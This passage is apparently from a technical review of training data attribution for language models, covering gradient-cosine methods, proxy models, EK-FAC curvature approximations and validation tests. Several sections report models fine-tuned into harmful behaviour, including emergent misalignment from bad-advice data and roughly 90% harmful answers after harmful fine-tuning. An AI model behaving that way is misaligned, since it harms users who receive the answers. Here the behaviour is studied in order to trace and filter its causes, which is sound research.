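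V holds the typical squared gradient of each parameter, and dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating. P is a random projection that compresses billions of numbers to 65,536. R describes how the compressed gradients vary together and replaces the Hessian. Chang and colleagues compute R partly from the queries, which gives less weight to whatever all queries share, such as prompt wording.

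The cosine compares the directions of the two gradients and ignores their lengths. Suppose a query and a relevant sentence both have the gradient (1, 0), and a long, irrelevant page has the gradient (10, 10). The dot product with the query is 1 for the sentence and 10 for the page, so the page ranks first. The cosines are 1 and 0.71, so the sentence ranks first.

On the 8-billion-parameter model, this step made more difference than any other. Chang and colleagues repeated their retrieval and tail-patch tests on the full training corpus instead of Wikipedia sentences:

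| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient product | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine, without R | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 84.5% | 0.83% |

The plain product is nearly useless even though it uses the same gradients from the same model as the cosine, which is clearly informative. A poor result on a large model may therefore come from a detail of the method rather than the model's size.

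TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank rises with both the model's number of parameters and its number of training tokens, meaning that the documents TrackStar rates as influential more often state the fact in question. Chang and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on documents that actually support their answers. But TrackStar may instead have become more accurate on larger models, and a retrieval test cannot distinguish between these explanations. The larger models' greater knowledge of the facts is a less likely cause. The three models answered 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% of the factual prompts correctly, but within the largest model the mean reciprocal rank was much the same for facts it got right (0.358) as for facts it got wrong (0.379).

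Tail-patch scores are a poor guide to whether a method's accuracy changes with model size, because they also depend on how much the model already knows. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a training step on the examples TrackStar selected raised the probability of a fact by 1.42% when the model had got it wrong and by 0.69% when the model had got it right. A larger model that knows more facts would therefore tend to have lower tail-patch scores even if attribution were equally accurate.

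Compressing each example to a fixed size may reduce accuracy more for larger models. For the two smaller models, TrackStar's scores had nearly stopped improving once the projection kept 65,536 numbers per example. For the largest model they were still improving, and Chang and colleagues stopped there only because of memory, since their index of the corpus already took up 87 terabytes. The same could happen with LoGra, which keeps 64 numbers per weight matrix even as the matrices get larger.

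### Failures on fine-tuned models

The best-known negative result comes from an older paper, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested three gradient methods on Llama 2 and Mistral, chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned both with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one experiment they mixed 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. Fine-tuning on even the mixture with 230 harmless examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to about 90%. They then checked whether the training example with the highest score for a harmful answer was itself harmful.

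The gradient methods were right for 92.5% to 95% of Llama 2's answers with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but for only 0.1% to 7.3% with 230 harmless examples, no better than the 8% expected from random guessing. Representation similarity, which picks the training example whose activations most resemble the query's, was right 97.7% of the time. Results varied more on other tasks. When Li and colleagues looked for training examples of the same type as the query, the gradient methods on Llama 2 reached 98% or more for arithmetic problems but only 14% to 39% for grammatical transformations, where representation similarity reached 100%.

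Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. Approximations to the inverse Hessian are inaccurate for models of this size. The formula assumes that fine-tuning converges, which it may not. The reason they consider most fundamental is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour.

They did not run the same experiments on smaller models, so their results don't show that size caused the failures. Their gradient formulas also use plain products without a cosine, and that version failed for Chang and colleagues. They judged the methods by labels, not by retraining. As a group, harmful examples clearly cause harmful answers, but they also resemble a harmful query in wording and topic. This resemblance gives representation similarity an advantage whether or not it identifies causes.

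Later experiments suggest that this advantage matters. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, on three instruction datasets and computed the LDS over 100 subsets of each. RDS, a form of representation similarity, scored 0.007 to 0.019, while LoGra scored 0.069 to 0.133. Li and colleagues found the opposite order, but their model was 14 times larger, so the change of test may not fully explain the difference.

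In another experiment, Dagli and colleagues planted copies of benchmark problems in the training data. AirRep's text encoder found the planted copy for 89.8% of the problems that the model had memorized and 94.2% of those it had not, so memorization made little difference to how well the encoder matched the text.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods on language models, supports part of the pessimism. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. Attribution methods did substantially worse when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which look like unsafe examples but train the model to do the opposite.

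The forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) and language models acting as judges were the most effective methods on fine-tuning data for OLMo, an open model. Refusal was the only behaviour its experiments found that filtering could remove. Several others appeared even after training on coding problems alone. When so much of the data can produce a behaviour, removing the highest-scoring examples may change little even if every score is correct.

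Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat, so researchers don't have to rely on labels at this stage. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, for example, describes rerunning a phase of OLMo 2's training that teaches the model which of two answers people prefer, after removing the 30,000 highest-ranked examples or swapping the preferred and rejected answers in them.

### Does the best method stay the best?

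A developer who only wants to choose a method can accept some loss of accuracy if the methods keep the same ranking as models grow. The ranking mostly holds in the pretraining table of Dagli and colleagues. It is identical at 286, 537 and 897 million parameters, but at 1.38 billion GTE overtakes LoGra, 0.128 to 0.114. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, given the doubts about LoGra's last score. A real reversal would be awkward because GTE doesn't use the model it is supposed to explain.

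*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) covers a wider range of model sizes, but it measures how much methods agree with each other, not how accurate they are. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including four sizes of Qwen3, on five datasets, and compared the scores that 12 methods gave to 1,000 documents in each case. The methods fell into groups according to the information they use, such as gradients, text embeddings or shared words, and these groups stayed much the same across models and datasets. The average correlation between groupings was 0.71 to 0.80, depending on the measure of agreement. Rankings from gradient methods and embedding methods had almost nothing in common.

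Methods that share the same gradients can get worse together, so their agreement can stay stable while their accuracy falls. Stable agreement does make it less likely that a single gradient method's results became noise at 8 billion parameters, because its agreement with the other gradient methods should then have dropped.

The ranking of methods depends far more on the task than on model size. GTE beat TF-IDF at every size in pretraining, but on the three instruction datasets it scored 0.009 to 0.017, behind TF-IDF's 0.025 to 0.072. AirRep scored below STRIDE in pretraining and on two of those datasets, but above it on the third. Jiao and colleagues found that the ranking also changed between data selection, toxic example detection and fact tracing. No method was best at all three, and in some applications a simple baseline that does no attribution, such as a language model used as a classifier,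 matched or beat the attribution methods.

The number of candidate documents can matter as much as the task. TRAK, the attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced with the LDS, reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it 300 distracting sentences per fact, as earlier studies had done. Among all 19.6 million sentences, it reached 0.001. Other gradient methods reached about 0.3 on the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the model did not cause the drop. Chang and colleagues traced most of it to the missing normalization and to a correction that TRAK applies once per document instead of once per token. These flaws had too little effect to be noticed with only 300 distractors. Changing only the correction, so that it was applied per token, raised the score to 0.122.

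## Can scores from a small model stand in for those of a large one?

Attribution on a large model takes a lot of compute even when nobody checks the scores by retraining. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that scoring 80 million training examples with TRAK takes about 2.8 × 10²² operations on an 8-billion-parameter language model, 3.5 times as many as training that model once on the same examples. Training a 125-million-parameter model and scoring the examples with it takes about 80 times less compute than doing both with the 8-billion-parameter model. Developers would therefore like to compute scores on a small proxy model and apply them to the large target model.

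To test this, researchers compute scores on the proxy, use them to choose changes to the target's training data, and retrain the target. For example, they might remove the highest-scoring examples and measure whether the behaviour in question becomes rarer. They might instead compute an LDS from the proxy's scores and retrainings of the target. In either test, if the proxy's scores do better than random ones, they contain some information about the target. If they do worse than the target's own scores, the difference shows how much accuracy is lost by using the proxy. Even when the difference is small, the proxy's scores may be inaccurate, because the target's own scores may be poor too.

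### The evidence from image classifiers

Khaddaj and colleagues ran the LDS version on ResNets, a family of image classifiers, and varied only the width of the layers. They computed TRAK scores at each width and compared them with retrainings of the widest network. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million labelled photographs, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with proxies that they describe as 1,000 times smaller than the target. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, it dropped sharply only when the proxies were more than 1,000 times smaller.

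The exact ratios are unclear because the parameter counts in the appendix don't match the main text, which gives the range of widths as 10,000-fold for ImageNet and 100,000-fold for CIFAR-10. In the appendix, the smallest ImageNet network has 242,000 parameters and the largest has 181 million, a ratio of about 750. For CIFAR-10, the ratio is about 16,000.

Unlike Dagli and colleagues, they tested all the scores against the same retrained networks, so training noise cannot explain differences between proxies.

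Researchers who work on attribution for language models cite this paper in support of proxies, but its LDS test covered only image classifiers.

Several features of the image experiment also made good results more likely than they would be with language models. All the networks for a given dataset had the same depth and saw the same images equally often, whereas larger language models are usually deeper and train on more text. Khaddaj and colleagues also used μP, which adjusts initial weights and learning rates to a network's width so that networks behave more alike as they get wider. They averaged the scores of eight networks at each width, which removes much of the noise from random seeds.

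The loss may also be small partly because the target model's own scores were weak. TRAK compressed every ImageNet gradient to 15,360 numbers regardless of network size, a 16-fold compression for the smallest network and a 12,000-fold compression for the largest. If this made the largest network's own scores less accurate, replacing them with a proxy's scores would lose less accuracy.

An LDS of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks of the target's outputs. Khaddaj and colleagues warn that better attribution methods could show a different trade-off between proxy size and accuracy. A method that captured more of what is specific to the large network might lose more accuracy when applied to a small one.

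*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) makes this warning more serious. It studied attribution by outsiders who have the training data but not the trained model, and found that scores from networks with no training on the data were still informative. Such scores can only reflect how similarly that kind of network processes two examples. If much of a low LDS comes from this similarity, a proxy of almost any size could preserve it without sharing anything that the large model learned.

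Zhang and colleagues also found that a proxy's architecture matters more than its size. Proxies from the target's architecture family approximated its attribution well even when their capacity differed, but proxies from a different family failed even when trained to imitate the target's outputs. This is encouraging for language models, nearly all of which are transformers. But they also point out that the LDS cannot be used to judge attribution for one particular trained model, because it describes the retrained models as a group. A developer who wants to know why a deployed model gave a certain answer needs attribution for that particular model.

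### Pretraining: finding toxic text with a small model

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of proxies across several sizes in language model pretraining. They trained four models from scratch, each for four passes over the same billion tokens of web text. Three came from the open Pythia series, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The fourth used the 1-billion-parameter design of Llama 3.2.

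Their aim was to make the models less toxic. Using EK-FAC, they gave every training token the score

score(token) = (ḡ_toxic − ḡ_safe)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(token)

where ḡ_toxic and ḡ_safe are the average loss gradients on toxic and harmless completions. The subtraction cancels the influence of tokens that help the model predict any text at all, such as commas. They then selected about 2% of the tokens, mostly from documents with many high scores, and retrained the model with the sign of the loss reversed on those tokens. Training therefore lowered the probability of the selected tokens instead of raising it.

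Coalson and colleagues measured toxicity by sampling 25 completions per prompt, taking the highest toxicity score on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging over the prompts. When the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on its own selection of tokens, the average fell from 0.585 to 0.118, a reduction of 0.467. They then tried every combination of proxy and target. Replacing a model's own selection with another model's changed the toxicity by at most 0.044. Larger proxies were not consistently better, and in several cases the 160-million-parameter model did about as well as the Llama model. Fluency was more sensitive to the choice of proxy. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, changed by up to 2.7, compared with values of 22 to 27 for models trained on their own selections.

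Scoring the corpus on an H100 took 145 hours with the Llama model and 7.5 hours with the smallest Pythia model and faster arithmetic. The faster arithmetic sped up the work about 2.5 times, so the smaller model accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 8.

This is good evidence that a small model can find a broad kind of text that matters to a larger one, but weaker evidence about attribution scores for individual documents. Toxic text is easy to recognize, and the query was an average over many toxic completions, so the proxy's scores did not have to explain any particular output. Toxicity classifiers can also find such text. Removing documents that a classifier flagged reduced the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's toxicity only to 0.375. This does not show that the classifier chose worse text, because Coalson and colleagues removed the documents it chose but penalized those chosen by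 their own method.

Removal also worked poorly with influence scores. In a preliminary experiment, Coalson and colleagues ranked whole documents with a standard influence function on the 160-million-parameter model, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the same model. Removing up to a tenth of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%, and removing half lowered it by 33%. Influence functions are supposed to predict the effect of removal, so a proxy's success with the penalty does not show that its scores predict how the target would behave if it were trained without the documents.

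The four models also cover only about an eightfold range in size, and all of them were trained on the same amount of text. A frontier model and a small proxy would differ far more in both size and amount of training text.

Coalson and colleagues also applied the method to fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that other researchers had pretrained on a different corpus. Tokens chosen using the 1-billion-parameter model reduced the larger model's toxicity more than self-chosen tokens reduced that of the smaller models. They did not compute scores on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown how much effectiveness, if any, was lost by using the proxy.

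### Fine-tuning: models disagree about which bad advice matters

Sorting examples of one kind is harder than separating toxic text from ordinary text. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this harder task on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They used three datasets of bad advice, about cars, careers and education, with 5,900 training examples each. They used LoRA to fine-tune eleven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model then answered 44 questions ten times each, and another language model judged how harmful the answers were.

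To test the scores, Paulo and colleagues removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring fifth of the examples, then fine-tuned the original model again. They repeated each experiment 12 times, with four initializations and three data orders. After training on all the career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave harmful answers about 45% of the time. The rate fell to about 40% without the highest-scoring fifth and rose to almost 55% without the lowest-scoring fifth. Removing a random fifth made hardly any difference.

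The gap between the two rates, about 15 percentage points for OLMo, measures how well the scores sort the examples. If a proxy model's scores produced rates of 43% and 51%, the gap would be 8 points, and the proxy would have recovered about half of OLMo's gap. The OLMo rates come from EK-FAC scores. To compare models, Paulo and colleagues used the cosine similarity between gradients, which is faster to compute and worked nearly as well.

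In detailed transfer tests on OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, scores from other models usually contained useful information, but each target model's own scores generally produced the largest gap. This pattern is hard to explain by differences in score quality alone, because if one model simply produced better scores, those scores should have worked best on all three targets. The models more likely respond differently to the same examples.

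The correlations between scores support the same conclusion. On the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and education advice, some pairs of models had negative correlations. By comparison, scores from two fine-tuning runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

Noise from seeds explains only a small part of the disagreement. If this noise limits the agreement between runs of the same model with different seeds to 0.8, it also shrinks the correlation between two models to about 0.8 times its true value. Correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 would then correspond to true values of about 0.4 to 0.75.

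Size did not predict transfer in any simple way, and a developer could not have picked the best proxy by choosing the largest one available or one from the same family. Among the four Qwen 2.5 models, each model's scores worked best on a neighbour in size, but transfer between two models was not equally good in both directions. Scores from the 14-billion-parameter model, for example, worked best on the 7-billion-parameter one but recovered only half of the gap. For some Qwen and Llama targets, the best outside scores came from a model of another family and a different size.

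These results qualify Zhang and colleagues' finding that a shared architecture family is enough for scores to transfer. All eleven models are transformers, yet their scores transferred only partially.

But the experiment may exaggerate the effect of size. Companies pretrained these models on different text, so two of them could respond differently to an example because of their earlier training rather than their size. In Coalson and colleagues' pretraining experiment, all the models had learned from the same billion tokens. The queries may also have differed, because Paulo and colleagues computed the query gradient from the misaligned model's own answers, and two models that were misaligned in different ways would have had somewhat different queries.

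### Fine-tuning: rewriting examples instead of removing them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for small proxies in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 64,000 examples and used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on abstention. For each model, they kept the top and bottom 2.5% of the ranking, 1,600 examples from each end.

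The 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models shared 41.5% of their highest-ranked examples and 49.5% of their lowest-ranked ones, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. But between 12.5% and 15.2% of Gemma 3 4B's lowest-ranked examples were among the highest-ranked for each of the other three models, at least five times the chance level. For these examples, the two models' scores predict opposite effects.

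Luo and colleagues then used the ranking from the smallest model to change the training data of the other three models. They kept the instructions but replaced the responses with either a refusal to answer or a statement of willingness to comply. Rewriting the examples selected with the small model's ranking generally changed abstention much more than rewriting random examples. The effect was sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker than when the examples were selected with the larger model's own ranking.

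However, an influence function predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, not of rewriting it. When Luo and colleagues deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, the effects were weak, inconsistent, and sometimes in the wrong direction, even when the examples for each model were selected using that model's own ranking. Paulo and colleagues got clear effects from deletion, but they removed 20% of a dataset in which every example was bad advice.

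Rewriting also does not require the scores to have the right sign. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, replacing random responses with refusals raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 47% to 50%. Replacing the responses in its own highest-ranked examples raised the share to 60%, and in its lowest-ranked examples to 63%. Examples at both ends of the ranking tend to contain unanswerable questions, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Scores from a small model can therefore identify good examples to rewrite by picking out the relevant topic, even if they are wrong about whether the original response helped or hurt. This would also explain how the small model's ranking could be useful for Gemma, where some of the signs appear to be reversed.

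### Fine-tuning: building a proxy from the target

The proxies discussed so far were separately trained models. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead compresses the target model to make the proxy, which therefore keeps much of what the target has learned.

They replace each weight matrix W by the product of two thin matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, but the product of a 4,096 by 512 matrix and a 512 by 4,096 matrix needs only 4.2 million. The standard way to choose the thin matrices is a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits W into components and keeps the largest. Chen and colleagues first reweight the matrix:

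S = C_δ^(1/2) · W · C_h^(1/2)

C_h describes how large the layer's inputs typically are in each direction, and C_δ describes how strongly the loss responds to the layer's outputs. The method keeps the largest components of S and then undoes the reweighting. Suppose W has two components, of sizes 3 and 2, and only one can be kept. A standard SVD keeps the first. If the inputs to the second are typically four times as large, and everything else is equal, the reweighted sizes are 3 and 8, so the method keeps the second.

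The next stage briefly trains the compressed model so that its gradients match the target model's gradients, projected into the smaller space, and its outputs stay close to the target's.

Chen and colleagues tested these proxies by using them to select fine-tuning data. Each proxy scored a set of instructions and responses by their gradient similarity to examples from three benchmarks. They then fine-tuned the target on the highest-scoring 5%. The table gives the target's average accuracy on the benchmarks, in percent, with each proxy's parameter count in brackets.

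| Target | Target's own scores | Separately trained proxy | Smallest compressed proxy | Largest compressed proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 47.54 (1.3B) | 48.97 (2.5B) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 45.65 (1.6B) | 47.06 (3B) |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 64.18 (1.5B) | 65.32 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 60.43 (3.3B) | 61.62 (5.8B) |

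Compressed proxies outperformed the separately trained proxy for every target model, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points at the smallest size and 1.5 to 2.9 at the largest. Most of the compressed proxies were larger than the separately trained one, which could explain part of the gain. The compressed proxy was smaller only for Qwen3, where it led by 0.37 points. When influence functions replaced gradient similarity, the smallest compressed proxies led by 0.8 points on Llama and 0.6 on Gemma.

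For three of the four targets, the largest compressed proxy's scores led to better data selection than the target's own scores. A proxy can't match the target's scores better than the target itself does, so benchmark accuracy is a poor measure of how closely a proxy matches them. Chen and colleagues compared scores directly in a small synthetic experiment with a four-layer network. As they compressed the network, the rank correlation with its original scores fell much faster under a standard SVD than under their method. Even a perfect correlation would mean only that the proxy reproduces the target's scores, including any errors in them.

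Scoring on a compressed proxy is faster than scoring on the target model, but not faster than scoring on an ordinary small model. For Llama 3.2 3B, computing the scores took about 90 minutes on the target, 40 minutes on the separately trained 1-billion-parameter model, and 43 to 51 minutes on a compressed proxy, including the time to build the proxy.

Compression also has limits. Chen and colleagues leave the token input and output layers at full size, and they cite evidence that models deteriorate sharply when the thin matrices keep less than about a tenth of the original rank. Their smallest proxies still have roughly 40% as many parameters as their targets. At that ratio, a proxy for a trillion-parameter model would have about 400 billion parameters.

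## Do curvature approximations get worse as models grow?

Developers can avoid the weaknesses of proxy models by computing attribution scores on the target model itself. Those scores depend on an approximation to the target's Hessian, which is far larger for a larger model. The LDS results between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters show only the combined effect of all the errors. Some of these errors should grow with the model and others should shrink.

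### Why nobody stores or inverts the Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. A typical weight matrix in GPT-2 small connects 768 inputs to 3,072 outputs, so it has 2.36 million parameters, and its block of the Hessian has 5.6 × 10¹² entries. Storing that block takes 22 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁹ operations, more than the whole pretraining run of Dagli and colleagues' 286-million-parameter model.

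Computing an influence function requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, not the inverse itself. Iterative solvers such as LiSSA approximate this product by repeatedly multiplying by the Hessian, without storing it. But they can take thousands of steps per query, and each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient. They may also become less accurate as models grow. In a convergence test from *HyperINF* (2024), LiSSA's results diverged from the correct values as the matrix dimension and the number of samples increased.

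### Building EK-FAC

EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with a simplified matrix that is easy to invert and can be reused for every query. It came from research on training algorithms. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

They start from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, which includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters. Unlike the true Hessian, G has no directions of downward curvature. They then set to zero every entry of G that links two layers, which leaves one block per weight matrix. This ignores cases where a change in one layer could replace a change in another because both affect the outputs in similar ways.

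The largest saving comes from splitting each block into two small matrices. On a single token, each entry of a weight matrix's gradient is one of the layer's inputs, a, multiplied by one of the loss gradients at its outputs, s. The block is an average over products of these, and K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds, replaces it with a product of two averages:

E[aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ssᵀ] = A ⊗ S

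The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so computing it only requires inverting the two small matrices.

| Weight matrix | Parameters | Entries in its Hessian block | Entries in A and S | Block entries per stored number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 × 3,072 | 2.36 million | 5.6 × 10¹² | 10 million | 555,000 |
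| 8,192 × 32,768 | 268 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.14 billion | 63 million |

The second size is typical of models with tens of billions of parameters. At that size, each stored number represents over 100 times as many entries as in GPT-2 small. The error is not necessarily 100 times larger, because A ⊗ S is exact at any size if the inputs and output gradients are statistically independent.

K-FAC gets the curvature wrong when a layer's inputs and output gradients are not independent. For example, a layer might have one input, a, and one output, with gradient s. On half of all tokens, a and s are both 2, and on the other half both are 0. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is (16 + 0)/2 = 8. K-FAC averages a² and s² separately, gets 2 for each, and multiplies them to get 4.

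Eigenvalue correction, the "E" in EK-FAC, fixes this kind of error. It keeps the eigenvector directions of A and S but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives 8 in the example. The directions do not change, so the approximation still misses any interaction between two of them. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that such structural errors remain however much data goes into the estimate. Their alternative avoids the Hessian. It randomly perturbs the trained parameters many times and measures whether the losses on the training example and the query rise and fall together.

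The last step is damping, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue so that nearly flat directions do not produce very large scores. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, that makes λ about 5. Influence then falls only from 0.01 to 0.0095 along the steep direction, but from 1 to 0.17 along the flat one.

Curvature is also harder to approximate in transformers because the gradient of a passage is a sum over its tokens. If the gradients of T tokens are unrelated, the curvature is T times that of one token, but if they are identical, it is T² times. For the 512-token passages that Grosse and colleagues used, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. They computed A and S as if tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues on whole passages. This corrects the strength of the curvature along each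 direction but not the directions themselves, and the error in the directions can be larger for longer passages.

Limited memory can also force a cruder approximation on larger models. For a weight matrix four times as wide as it is tall, EK-FAC stores 5.25 numbers per parameter, whatever the matrix's size. Grosse and colleagues reduced this storage for their 52-billion-parameter model by splitting A and S into two blocks each and ignoring the links between the blocks. They tested the effect of splitting only on an 810-million-parameter model, where the scores still correlated closely with those of full EK-FAC. Computing time also grows faster than model size, because finding the eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of a layer's width. The larger matrix in the table has 114 times as many parameters as the smaller one but takes about 1,200 times as long.

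### Compressing the gradients

Methods such as TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar compress the gradients before estimating curvature. A random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix with k rows, which leaves k numbers, so the curvature fits in a k × k matrix. The error this adds to simple comparisons between gradients hardly depends on the size of the model. An ordinary random projection changes the cosine between two gradients by roughly 1/√k, or about 0.004 when k = 65,536.

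Inverting the curvature after projection is riskier. Suppose the projection compresses the two-parameter example to a single number by adding the two entries of each gradient and dividing by √2. The projected curvature is the average of 100 and 1, or 50.5, which mostly reflects the steep direction. The training example with gradient (1, 1) then has an influence of 0.02 on both queries, although the correct values are 0.01 and 1.

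Grosse and colleagues expect a similar problem in language models. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian makes most directions about equally important, so a projection to few dimensions may discard much of what matters. Keeping k fixed makes this worse in larger models, because each of LoGra's 64 numbers represents about 37,000 parameters in the smaller matrix above and 4.2 million in the larger one. This may be why extra dimensions still helped TrackStar on its largest model.

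Compressing query gradients also seems to work well, even on a very large model. A query's gradient for a weight matrix has a rank no higher than the number of tokens in the query, so it contains far less information than its size suggests. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian can raise the rank, but Grosse and colleagues found that a rank-32 approximation still gave nearly the same scores on their 52-billion-parameter model. For the larger matrix in the table, this approximation needs 1.3 million numbers instead of 268 million. The test compared compressed scores with uncompressed ones but did not check whether either matches retraining.

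### What influence functions approximate

Even an exact inverse would not make influence functions match retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the discrepancy into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap. Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes a small move from the trained ones. Neural networks have many good solutions, and retraining may reach a different one.
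2. The proximity gap. Damping acts as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
3. The non-convergence gap. If training stopped early, continuing without one example changes the model mostly because it gets more training.
4. Linearization error. The formula extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in an example's weight to its complete removal.
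5. Solver error. This is the error in multiplying the gradient by the inverse of G, and it includes the approximations that EK-FAC makes to G.

The first three parts arise because influence functions answer a different question from the one retraining answers. Bae and colleagues describe that question with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which gives the parameters θ that minimize

(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖²

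Here θₛ are the trained parameters, and D measures how far the model's predictions on the N training examples differ from the trained model's. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the removed example z, with ε = 1/N for full removal, and the last term is the damping penalty. The PBRF is thus the model obtained by starting at θₛ and unlearning z while changing the other predictions and the parameters as little as possible.

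To see how much the choice of question matters, they removed 20 training examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that classify handwritten digits. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and each of three kinds of ground truth.

| Network | Retraining from the original initialization | Further training from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
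| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 examples, a correlation has a random error of about 0.23, so none of the values in the first column is distinguishable from zero. Single removals are also noisy, and influence functions do better when researchers remove data in bulk. Still, a good match with the PBRF shows only that the calculation is accurate, not that training without a document would have the predicted effect.

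Bae and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on newspaper text. They stopped after 10 passes because the model had begun to overfit, and non-convergence was the largest part of the discrepancy. Developers of large language models also stop well before convergence, so this gap is likely to persist at scale. The gap is not entirely an error in influence functions, because it includes the effect of extra training, which is separate from the effect of removing a document. Errors that accumulate over a long training run are a separate problem.

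### Width and depth

Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, and the small-scale evidence differs for width and depth. In a digit classifier, Bae and colleagues found that linearization error fell as they widened the layers, which fits the known tendency of wide networks to behave more like linear functions of their parameters. They found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts.

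Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) reached more pessimistic conclusions in an older paper, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They trained networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, using Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers. The Spearman correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width grew from 8 to 50 units. It also dropped considerably in networks with eight layers, where the largest curvature was higher. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the correlation a great deal, from 0.51 to 0.97 in one small network.

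The results on width can both be true. Basu and colleagues measured total agreement with retraining, while Bae and colleagues measured linearization error, which was already one of the smaller sources of disagreement. In a wider network, influence estimates may match the PBRF more closely even as the PBRF moves further from retraining. The two papers do disagree about depth, and neither is strong evidence about language models. Each correlation on Iris covers at most 25 training examples and a single test flower, the one with the highest loss.

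A later experiment with far more retraining supports the view that curvature approximations get worse as networks get deeper. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on 1,797 images of digits and computed the LDS from 5,000 retrainings per setting. They compared the exact Hessian with successively cruder approximations. More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian and G did best, followed by G without links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Deeper networks had larger curvature errors and a lower LDS with every method, while width made little difference.

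They also measured how much of the total drop in LDS, from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, came from each approximation:

| Approximation | 1 layer | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the Hessian with G | 12% | 40% | 19% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 9% | 25% | 26% |
| Using the directions of A and S | 34% | 12% | 30% |
| Leaving out eigenvalue correction | 46% | 24% | 24% |

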